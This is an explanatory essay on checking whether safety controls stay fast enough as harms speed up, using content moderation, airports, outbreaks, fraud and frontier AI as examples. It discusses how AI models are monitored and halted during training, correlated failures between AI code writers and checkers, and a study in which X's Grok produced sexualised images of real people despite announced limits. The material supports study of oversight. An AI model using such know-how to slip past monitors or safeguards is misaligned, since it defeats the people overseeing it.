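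Effective compute is a better trigger for testing than calendar time if the developer can measure it. Gains made after the initial training are hard to include. A new tool or better prompting may greatly improve a model without further training, and in 2024 Anthropic used calendar time for such gains because it had no precise measure of them.

Models can also reach the top of a test before its designers have finished a harder one. In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it didn't publish results with longer tasks until November. At the current pace, models improve about 3.5-fold in that time. A model at the top of a test scores about the same as a far stronger one, so the test no longer measures progress.

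Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours, it would need about 4,050 hours of skilled work, or roughly two years for one person. Many people can work at the same time, but the total hours double whenever the horizon doubles.

Suppose a team starts building a test with enough room for the best model's ability to double twice, and the test takes eight months to build. If ability doubles every seven months, the test will be useful for six months after it is finished. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach the test's limit before it is ready. AI might eventually help to write tests faster, but when models designed evaluations for METR in November, the evaluations were not yet useful.

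### A waiting period between models

Another approach is to delay the next model until people have examined the current one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

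An ordinary METR evaluation would fit easily into 60 days. An investigation like the one at Anthropic, which took 78 days plus another week to publish, would fit only into 90. How much the wait slows progress depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If a company normally builds a new generation every six months and stops all work for 90 days each time, each generation takes nine months, which slows progress by a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

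*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A company with several models and plenty of money can wait more easily than a small competitor. But the rule would apply only to much stronger models, which few small companies can build.

Anthropic's policy includes an argument against waiting alone, which is that less careful developers could catch up or take the lead. A law requiring the wait would solve this among the companies it covers, but not for competitors abroad. How dangerous a 60-day wait is then depends on how far ahead the waiting companies are, since it would erase a one-month lead but not a six-month one.

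The law would also have to define "much stronger". If it meant a doubled time horizon, a company could release a series of models, each with 1.8 times the time horizon of the last, and never have to wait. After three steps, the time horizon would be almost six times as long as at the start. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. They would still need a test that can reliably detect a doubling, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned more than three doublings.

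## Monitoring the assumption and agreeing the response in advance

A timing margin can go out of date soon after somebody calculates it. If the moderation team found in March that harmful posts take 72 hours to reach half their audience, the figure could be wrong by May, and the team wouldn't know unless someone had the job of measuring it again.

Military planners had a slower version of this problem in the late 1980s. The US Army was trying to plan 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. RAND, a research organization, developed an alternative. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps for testing a plan that already exists:

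1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on.
2. Pick out those that could plausibly fail during the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are changes named in advance that would oblige people to revisit the plan.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar applies the steps to a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on a free table, a working car and dry weather. Booking the table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow their car is a hedging action, and a forecast of rain is a signpost.

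The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform's profits depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the oil and gas market to 35 percent. According to Dewar and colleagues, Shell's planners asked what would have to happen in Moscow for the limit to disappear, and named reformers whose rise would be a warning, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

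### Asking whether an assumption could fail

Leveson adapted RAND's method to accidents. For each assumption behind a safety control, she asks whether it could fail during the system's lifetime. She doesn't ask how likely that is, because such estimates are often badly wrong for new technology. Boeing assumed that a certain battery problem on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the assumed rate.

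The moderation team asks whether a harmful post could ever reach half of its audience within, say, 36 hours. A single program that reposts automatically would make this possible, so the team puts the assumption on the list even if nobody can estimate when such programs will become common.

Almost any assumption could fail, so the list can become long. Leveson argues that most entries don't need constant attention. Good design can keep some assumptions true, and others need checking only after a particular change. For example, a platform might measure how fast posts spread whenever it changes the software that recommends them.

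Someone still has to check that the assumption holds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of the aircraft's collision-warning system had assumed that pilots would follow its instructions over an air traffic controller's, and that airlines would train them to do so. Leveson reports that the airline involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and that apparently nobody had made sure that it did.

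Leveson therefore recommends recording how and when someone will check each assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. One of her examples is the independent authority that NASA set up after the loss of the shuttle Columbia to approve technical decisions that affected safety. The authority helps only if engineers wait for its approval, and they might stop waiting if reviews take too long. A rise in review times would be an early warning, and the agreed action would be to find the cause and bring the times down.

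Agreeing the action before the assumption fails is important because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that the person who monitors the assumption should not be the manager responsible for the budget or schedule.

### Evidence and workload

Researchers tried an early-warning method based on Leveson's approach at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. Staff already used six of them, and managers considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial shows that the method can find warning signs that experienced staff have missed and consider useful, but not that the plant became safer.

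The workload seems manageable. An early version of the method produced a list of 250 risks for NASA's independent authority, most of which didn't need continual checking, while the shuttle program had 600 monthly metrics. Leveson also wrote down the assumptions behind the collision-warning system without unreasonable effort, but she acknowledges that this experience is not scientific proof. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026) applies a similar process to British roads, but again to show that it is feasible.

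RAND's method has the same gap in its evidence. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar recalls pointing out to a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The company had not fully considered the possibility of a downturn when one came, so it was less surprised but not entirely prepared.

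### Safety arguments that need updating

Some industries already require companies to monitor their assumptions. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Manufacturers must also define safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer that claims its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop gently could count emergency stops per 1,000 kilometres and reconsider the claim if the number passes a limit. According to the slides *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), the indicators should also help show whether the assumptions in the safety case are true.

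In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator is still within the limit, and that a warning may leave engineers too little time to respond. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting accidents that no indicator predicted, or by checking whether the same warning recurs before engineers have finished analysing the last one. If an analysis takes ten days and the warning comes every four, the engineers are falling behind and need an immediate precaution. Precautions range from slowing the cars to taking the whole fleet off the road. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tested this early proposal.

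AI developers are beginning to adopt safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

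A model can also change while its safety case stays the same. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change during the period a safety claim covers. A developer might write that a claim holds for six months unless the model gains internet access or becomes able to complete tasks twice as long as before. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a research review, describes work in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

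### An entry in the register

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording reasons to doubt a safety argument, with spaces for the assumptions, the triggering event, the monitoring and the response. The moderation team could keep a register with a similar entry for each timing assumption:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of user reports handled within 24 hours |
| Latest reading | 100% |
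| Timing assumption | A harmful post takes at least 36 hours to get half of its views |
| Source | Sample from March, with a half-life of 72 hours |
| Current values | Half-life of 60 hours; removal 36 hours after posting; timing margin of 1.7 |
| Known gap | Posts that nobody has found |
| Owner | A data analyst who doesn't report to the head of moderation |
| Check | Every Monday |
| Signposts | A new automatic reposting tool; a change to the recommendation software; an alarm from the weekly measurements |
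| Shaping action | Limit how often new accounts can repost |
| Hedging action | Train staff from other teams to review urgent posts |
| Agreed action | Repeat the measurement within a day; if it is right, call in the trained staff and choose a lasting repair within a week |

The assumption uses 36 hours because users take 12 hours to report a typical post, the team takes another 24 to remove it, and the company has decided that no more than half of the harm may occur before removal. At the current half-life of 60 hours, that share is 34 percent. It was 29 percent in March, and the on-time rate alone would not show the increase.

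### Showing both speeds

One simple improvement is to show every measure of the defender's speed beside a measure of the harm's speed:

| Defender's speed | Harm's speed |
|---|---|
| Time from ignition to the fire crew's arrival | Time from ignition to flashover |
| Time from a patch's release to its installation | Time from its release to the first attack |
| Time from posting to removal | Time from posting to half of the views |
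| Time from an outbreak's emergence to a full response | Doubling time of cases |
| Time between tests of an AI model | Doubling time of the ability tested |

The dashboard should show both speeds as well as their ratio, because the ratio can stay the same when harm and the team's response both get faster. Both figures should also be recent. If the harm time halves every six months and the team measures it once a year, the margin on the dashboard will be four times too high by the end of the year.

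### Adding up small changes

Weekly measurements of harm time go up and down by chance. If the team sets an alarm for any reading below 36 hours, one odd week could trigger it, but half a year at 40 hours would not. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up deviations until they cross a limit. Factories use it to notice when a machine is slowly drifting out of adjustment. The formula is:

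S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

S is the running total, which starts at zero. For harm time, x can be:

x = log2(baseline harm time ÷ observed harm time)

This makes x equal to 0 if the harm time hasn't changed, 1 if it has halved and 2 if it has fallen to a quarter. The allowance, k, is the amount of change that the team ignores. S can't fall below zero, so a long period of slow posts doesn't delay the alarm when posts speed up.

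Suppose k is 0.25 and the limit is 2. If the half-life drops from 72 hours to 36 and stays there, x is 1 and S rises by 0.75 a week, reaching 2.25 and triggering the alarm in week three. If only one week is unusual, S reaches 0.75 and returns to zero after three normal weeks.

| New half-life | Weekly rise in S | Alarm | Harm before removal at 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 0.01 | After almost 3 years | 34% |
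| 54 hours | 0.17 | Week 13 | 37% |
| 36 hours | 0.75 | Week 3 | 50% |
| 18 hours | 1.75 | Week 2 | 75% |
| 9 hours | 2.75 | Week 1 | 94% |

Choosing the allowance is therefore also a decision about risk. With k at 0.25, the team accepts a half-life of 60 hours almost indefinitely. If that means too much harm, the team needs a smaller allowance, which will cause more false alarms.

The number of false alarms depends on how much the readings vary. Suppose the true half-life stays at 72 hours and about two thirds of the weekly readings fall between 51 and 102 hours. If the errors are independent from week to week and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a false alarm occurs about once every six and a half years. If about two thirds of the readings instead fall between 36 and 144 hours, which is twice as wide a range on that scale, a false alarm occurs about once every four months.

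With the noisier readings, the team could raise the limit to 4. False alarms would then come about every 18 months, but the team would normally need six weeks to notice a halving instead of three. Measuring four times as many posts would be better, since it would bring the readings back to the narrower range without slowing the alarm, but it takes more work. An organization with 20 indicators would still get about three false alarms a year, even if each indicator had only one every six and a half years. The agreed action in the register therefore starts with repeating the measurement, which takes little effort.

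The baseline has to stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it. Suppose the harm time falls by 10 percent a month and the team resets the baseline every month. Each month's change is smaller than the allowance, so the alarm never sounds, even though the harm time falls by more than 70 percent in a year. The stock market's limit-up/limit-down rule allows a slow decline in the same way, because it compares prices with a five-minute average that moves with them.

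### The fastest cases may be missing

The team can measure harm time only on posts it has found. Suppose that every week 60 harmful posts spread slowly, with a half-life of 72 hours, and 40 spread fast, with a half-life of three hours. Users report 90 percent of the slow posts but only 10 percent of the fast ones, because most people have stopped looking at the fast ones before anyone complains. The team therefore finds 54 slow posts and four fast ones, and the median half-life of the posts it finds is 72 hours.

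If the number of fast posts then doubles to 80, the team finds 54 slow posts and eight fast ones. The median is still 72 hours and S stays at zero, although most of the harmful posts now spread fast. The team can also find a larger share of fast posts than slow ones, since a post that spreads fast may reach more people and attract more reports. Without other information, the team can't tell which effect is larger.

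Leveson expects a monitoring program that relies mainly on reported incidents to have limited success, partly because people don't report every error. She recommends adding regular audits. The moderation team could follow a random sample of posts from the moment they go up, whether or not anyone reports them. It would have to save a copy of each, because it couldn't review a post the next day if the author had deleted it after two hours. Harmful posts are rare, so a purely random sample would have to be very large. Sampling more heavily from new accounts or popular posts would find more of them, but the team would have to correct for this when estimating the total.

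Reports from outside take fewer resources to collect. Journalists, researchers and victims' charities may hear about posts that disappeared before any user reported them to the platform. But they often hear about the most striking cases, so their reports can show that fast cases exist, but not how common they are.

Comparing two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose users report 50 harmful posts in a week and a charity's search finds 40, with 20 posts on both lists. Users reported half of the posts the charity found, so they probably reported about half of all harmful posts, which puts the total at around 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing. If both sources tend to miss the fastest posts, however, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

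Two AI detectors can easily have correlated errors. Suppose each misses 20 percent of harmful posts. If their errors are independent, both miss 4 percent of those posts. But if both catch every post in an easy half and each independently misses 40 percent of the difficult half, both miss 8 percent of all harmful posts.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to AI models that write software and models that check it. To measure how much the checker's failures depend on the writer's, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws made by the writing model by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A result above 1 means the two models tend to fail in the same places. Buying the models from different companies may not solve the problem, because the companies may have trained them on much of the same data. People share weaknesses too. Ghanem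 cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than would be expected by chance. Nobody has directly measured whether AI models that write, defend and test software all fail together, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Suppose the alarm is real and the half-life has fallen from 72 hours to 36. Half of the harm now comes before removal. The company could shorten its deadline, start a review after a certain number of views, or slow the spread of posts:

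| Repair | Example | Harm before removal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the deadline | Handle reports in 6 hours instead of 24 | 29% | Night shifts and more hurried decisions |
| Trigger checks by amount of change | Start the 24-hour review when a post reaches 1,000 views, without waiting for a report | 38% for a post that would get 100,000 views | Reviewing many popular but harmless posts |
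| Slow the fast process | Limit sharing until the half-life is back to 72 hours | 29% | Delays for harmless posts |

A shorter deadline is the easiest response to explain and enforce, and CISA chose it for the most dangerous software flaws. But it can't prevent the harm done before a user reports a post.

Checks triggered by the amount of change adjust automatically when events speed up, but they make the workload unpredictable. On a day of big news, thousands of harmless posts could reach 1,000 views within an hour. The trigger would also miss a post that harms one person but is seen by only 300 classmates. Measuring change continuously can also be expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of the cost for an AI developer.

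Slowing the process gives existing controls time to work, which is the purpose of trading halts, payment holds and waits between AI models. Most of the burden, though, falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

A delay also needs a rule for when it ends. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed paused workloads one by one before letting them resume, and kept many paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. According to The Next Web, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that slowing AI development should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. A fixed delay is easier for outsiders to verify, but it can end before the problem is solved or last longer than needed.

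Some repairs take too long to be left until the alarm sounds. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking whether there will be a warning and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. If no warning is likely, they ask whether the action would still be quick enough after the assumption had failed. If not, planners should consider acting now. The moderation team needs three weeks to detect a halving of the harm time, and might need another three months to hire a night shift. If it started hiring only after detection, then for almost four months half of the harm would come before removal. Training other staff in advance, as in the register, would shorten that period.

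### Letting machines act first

When a post has a half-life of three hours, even a well-prepared team may be too slow. The company can authorize its software in advance to act without human approval, as long as people can undo the action. The software might stop recommending a post that is spreading unusually fast until a moderator reviews it, but it shouldn't delete the author's account. A bank's software might hold a payment, and a developer's software might pause a training run without erasing the model.

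Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much freedom an automated system should have: whether a decision can be reversed, how serious its consequences are, how urgent it is, whether someone can check the result, and whether an attacker might manipulate the system. Manipulation is also a concern for signposts, which Dewar and colleagues say should be hard to fake. If a sudden burst of shares makes the software restrict a post, a group that wants to silence an opponent could produce the burst itself.

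Even a reversible action becomes harder to undo as time passes. If the software completely hides a harmless news post with a half-life of three hours, the post could lose up to 37 percent of its views in two hours and 94 percent in 12 hours. The company could therefore make each restriction expire after two hours unless a moderator renews it. It could also limit how many posts the software may restrict in an hour, so that a fault doesn't silence thousands of people before anyone notices.

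日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate system can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But if staff took an hour to notice a problem and ten more minutes to decide what to do, the model would keep running for more than 70 minutes after the problem began.

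## Testing the indicator with planted events and replayed incidents

Suppose the cashiers at a supermarket refused to sell alcohol to 50 teenagers last month. Like the ticket shop's log of blocked purchases, this number doesn't show how many others they served. So the manager sends in 20 adults who look about 16, and the cashiers serve 12 of them without asking for identification. The cashiers probably fail to check about half or more of the customers who look that young.

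A seeded test like this one puts a harmless, known event into a live system to see whether and when the system detects it. The tester knows how many events there were and when each started, whereas people often have to guess both for real events. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* gives this advantage as a reason for adding artificial cases to health data, where it can be hard to establish when an outbreak began or whether there was one.

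### Planting an event

The moderation team's register lists posts that nobody has found as a known gap. A seeded test of that gap could take six steps:

1. Choose a harmless event. The tester writes 40 adverts for an illegal drug that doesn't exist and makes them visible only to test accounts and the platform's own staff and software.
2. Set the pace from a faster scenario. Harmful posts currently have a half-life of 60 hours, but the test accounts view the adverts on a schedule with a half-life of 12 hours.
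3. Hide the test. The moderators don't know about it, and nothing marks the adverts as fake. One senior manager knows and can stop the test in an emergency.
4. Record when each advert goes up, when somebody or something notices it, and when it comes down.
5. Compare these times with what the indicator showed.
6. Clean up. The tester deletes the adverts and removes them from the statistics and from the detection software's training data, so that the software doesn't learn to recognize tests.

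Suppose test accounts report 20 of the adverts 12 hours after they go up, and nobody reports the other 20. The team removes every reported advert 20 hours after the report, so the dashboard shows 100 percent. But by then those adverts have been up for 32 hours and have received 84 percent of their views. The software finds only four of the 20 unreported adverts.

### False weapons in real luggage

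Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their daily work doesn't show how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds an old X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these false threats.

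The researchers also asked 51 screeners from the airport to rate 600 of the images. The screeners said about a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. An airport could check for this by scoring screeners separately on the realistic images.

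The false threats also change the screener performance they are used to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and one purpose of the images is to keep screeners alert by making threats appear more often. A score from a machine that shows the images may therefore overstate how well screeners detect threats on a machine without them.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had switched off the test images on some new machines for an extended period because of incompatible software, according to Grover's (2016) testimony, *Aviation Security*, for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In the 2013 financial year, almost 14 percent of airports reported no results from these tests. A national average based on the other airports would not have revealed the problem.

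The TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Local TSA staff ran most of these tests, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to check their results at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and the first results suggested the local tests had not stayed secret. By 2019 the TSA was moving its covert tests to a separate inspection office, according to GAO's 2019 testimony, also called *Aviation Security*.

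Undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had even more success, getting weapons or explosives past the TSA 95 percent of the time in tests that became public in 2015, according to Good Morning America. This is consistent with the 88 percent catch rate at the European airport, because a false image tests only whether a screener can read an X-ray, while the undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners.

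### Simulated outbreaks and pretend patients

Health researchers can test outbreak detection methods by adding artificial outbreaks to old data. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) used daily counts from nine emergency departments in the Seattle area. The researchers created 310 artificial outbreaks of 5 to 50 cases, lasting between 1 and 32 days, and added each one to the real counts on many dates. They then ran six statistical methods, each set to average one alert per 100 days on data with no added outbreaks.

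The best method detected 54 percent of the outbreaks. It detected 85 percent when the condition normally brought in two patients a day, but only 28 percent when the condition brought in 60, because a few extra patients are harder to notice among many.

Fast outbreaks were easier to detect than slow ones of the same size. The best method caught 73 percent of those in which all the extra patients arrived on one day. But Jackson and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected no matter when the alert came, so a higher detection rate doesn't mean a health department would have had time to act. If outbreaks became faster, the department's detection rate could improve while it had less time to respond.

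A test therefore also has to record the delay. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a review, describes a similar test of BioSense, a surveillance system of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Depending on the settings, BioSense detected between 24 and 77 percent of the artificial outbreaks and took 3.3 to 6.1 days to detect them. If cases double every seven days, they grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in that time. If they double every three days and the delay stays the same, they grow by a factor of 2.1 to 4.1.

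These simulations test only the statistics. Every patient in the data has already gone to a hospital, and the hospital has already reported the visit, so the researchers can't measure delays at those stages. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* calculates how much sooner the statistics would raise an alarm than a doctor would find anthrax in a patient's blood. This comparison is useful because a surveillance system can detect every planted outbreak and still save no time if doctors always notice first.

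New York City's health department tested hospitals with pretend patients. It ran 95 unannounced drills in 49 emergency departments between December 2015 and May 2016, according to Medical Xpress' *Drills assess ER response to communicable disease* (2017). Each patient described symptoms and recent travel that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78 percent of the drills. The median time from arrival was 1.5 minutes for the mask and 8.5 minutes for isolation.

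In the remaining 21 or so drills, a real patient could have infected other people in the waiting room. A hospital's records might not show such failures, because staff who don't suspect measles have no reason to record that they failed to isolate someone.

### Reporting fake nude images to X

Outsiders can also run seeded tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create nude images of five women who don't exist and posted each image ten times on the social network X. They reported 25 posts through X's form for nudity published without consent and the other 25 as copyright violations. X removed all of the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the others in the three weeks the researchers watched.

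X's average removal time for these 50 reports would have been 20 hours, because the average would have left out the 25 images that stayed up. All 50 images had been up for at least ten days before the researchers reported them, so X's own systems had plenty of time to find them.

The copyright and nudity reports differed in more than their label. US copyright law requires platforms to remove material promptly after a valid notice, which must include a legal statement and the sender's address. When Li and colleagues tried a shorter copyright message in a preliminary test, X asked for more information. Whatever the cause of the delay, a victim who chose the nudity form would have waited at least three weeks longer than one who could claim copyright. Victims often can't claim copyright, because it normally belongs to whoever took the photo.

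To avoid harm, the researchers used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the women didn't resemble anyone real, and posted from new accounts with few followers. The posts received an average of eight views in three weeks. The low exposure protected other users, but it means the test can't show how X would have treated an image that was spreading quickly.

The law has changed since then. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that platforms now risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation if they miss the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline. Li told Hindi that the legal pressure could work, though victims still have to find and report the images themselves. Repeating the audit would show whether X now handles both kinds of report equally fast.

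Newly announced safeguards need testing too. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which X's chatbot, Grok, had generated an image. X had already announced limits on editing photos of real people, but about 3 percent of the conversations had produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Because the researchers sampled real requests rather than planting their own, they couldn't control what users asked for. Test requests with photos of people who don't exist could show which wordings get past the safeguard and how long X takes to notice.

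### Planting fraud

GAO investigators tested US health insurance subsidies by inventing 20 people and applying for subsidised insurance in their names (Bagdoyan, 2025, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*). In September 2025, 18 of them still had coverage, costing the government more than $10,000 a month. Four of the 20 had first applied in October 2024. The federal insurance marketplace asked for documents in some of these four cases, received none and still approved all four.

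GAO warns that these results can't be generalized to everyone who enrols, so they don't mean that 90 percent of fraudulent applications succeed. But they show that fake applicants can stay covered for months. The agency that runs the marketplace had last updated its fraud risk assessment in 2018, although the program and its controls had changed since then.

Banks can test their card systems in a similar way. In 2019 Mastercard introduced Threat Scan, which imitates the transactions of known criminals and shows a bank how its system responds (Saidam, 2019, *Mastercard Launches Threat Scan to Assess Bank Fraud Exposure*). Threat Scan started with about 500 scenarios, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard*. Mastercard said many banks in its pilot were surprised by the results, but its announcement gives no detection rates.

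A test based on known crimes can't show whether a bank would catch a new kind, but the bank could at least vary the speed of the known ones and the number of accounts they use. If its software stops 5,000 test payments an hour from one account, the tester can try five payments an hour from each of 1,000 accounts.

### Replaying an incident at higher speed

A tester can also replay a past incident without planting an event. The tester takes the incident's timeline and identifies the intervals that could become shorter. These are divided by 2, 5 and 10 in turn, while the response time stays unchanged, to find the speed at which the control first acts too late.

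Suppose a thief logs in to a customer's bank account, adds a new recipient after 30 minutes, sends a small test payment after an hour and empties the account after two hours. The bank's software flags the new recipient immediately, and an employee needs 20 minutes to reach the customer and block the account.

| Speed | New recipient | Test payment | Account emptied | Bank blocks account | Result |
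|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 50 min | The thief gets nothing |
| 2 times | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 35 min | The test payment goes through |
| 5 times | 6 min | 12 min | 24 min | 26 min | The thief empties the account 2 minutes before the block |
| 10 times | 3 min | 6 min | 12 min | 23 min | The thief empties the account 11 minutes before the block |

The tester can also calculate the breaking point directly:

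highest safe speed-up = time from the alert to the harm ÷ response time

The thief took 90 minutes to empty the account after adding the new recipient, so the bank can protect most of the money as long as thieves are less than 4.5 times as fast. In the 2025 break-in, the second criminal group started work after 70 minutes, so a security team that responds in 20 minutes could still respond in time to intruders up to 3.5 times as fast.

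AI can't shorten every interval. Software can fill in a form faster, but it can't speed up the delivery of a bank card by post. Similarly, a health department that replays an outbreak that met the 7-1-7 target should shorten, say, the time between introductions of the disease, but not the incubation period of a known virus. Jackson and colleagues used a related technique when they compressed or stretched the case curves of historical outbreaks to durations between 1 and 32 days.

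The response may also slow down when incidents multiply. If the thief's software attacks 100 customers at once and five employees each need 20 minutes per customer, the last customers wait 400 minutes. A replay with only one victim would not show this delay.

### Running today's test on older models

AI developers can replay history by giving a current test to a series of older models. Suppose a developer has a hacking test that raises an alarm at a score of 30 percent. The developer runs the test on six models, A to F, released three months apart, and they score 4, 9, 16, 25, 48 and 70 percent. The developer knows from later investigations that D was the first model that could carry out a dangerous attack. Because D scored only 25 percent, the test would not have raised the alarm until E, three months too late.

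If the developer lowered the threshold to 15 percent, the alarm would come at C, one model before the danger. The developer can simulate each model improving twice as much on the last by skipping every second model. With A, C and E, the alarm still comes at C. But with B, D and F, it comes at D, which is already dangerous, so the lower threshold gives no reliable warning at the faster pace.

The developer can do this only if it has separate evidence of when the ability appeared. Newer models may also have been trained on the test questions, which would raise their scores. Today's tools and prompts may bring out abilities in an old model that nobody could have found at the time. The developer could run each old model twice, with the tools of its day and with current ones, to measure the difference.

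### How many tests are enough

If a system notices every planted event, its true miss rate may still be above zero. The chance that a system with a miss rate of p catches n events in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 10 percent, the chance of 30 catches in a row is about 4 percent, so 30 catches are fairly good evidence that the miss rate is lower than that. The general rule is:

95 percent upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

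*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications. The rule works well when there are more than about 30 cases.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate is probably below | Time needed at one test a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 months |
| 100 | 3% | 2 years |
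| 300 | 1% | Almost 6 years |

One miss in 30 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 10 to about 15 percent. If a control has to act in time, the tester should count a late catch as a miss.

The last column is a problem when events are speeding up, because after six years of weekly tests, the oldest results come from conditions that may no longer exist. Running all 300 tests in a month would avoid this, but if each takes a moderator five minutes, they would use up 25 hours that the team could have spent on real reports.

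The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. X removed all copies of the same woman's image within minutes of each other, which suggests that its staff handled them as a batch. If the 25 copyright reports were independent, X's true failure rate for such reports would probably be below about 11 percent. If X made only five decisions, one for each woman, that limit rises to 45 percent.

Even thousands of independent tests can't make up for a lack of realism. In the airport study, each false weapon appeared about 376 times a year on average, so the airport could measure its screeners' catch rate very precisely. But that rate applies only to the weapons in the software's library, placed where the software puts them.

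### Speed and side effects

Passing a test shows only that the control works at the speed tested. A moderation team that catches 300 planted posts in time when their half-life is 12 hours could still be too late for every post with a half-life of three hours. The tester should try faster speeds until the control fails, then record the speed at which it failed in the assumption register. If the team fails at a half-life of six hours and the weekly measurements show that the half-life of real posts has dropped from 60 hours to 15, the team has time to prepare.

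Live tests can cause harm. A pretend measles patient may occupy an isolation room that a real patient needs, and a bank employee who believes a planted fraud is real may freeze an innocent customer's account. Replays and simulations avoid these risks, so an organization can use them first to find the speeds at which a control is likely to fail. It then needs only a few live tests near those speeds to check whether people respond as quickly as it assumed.
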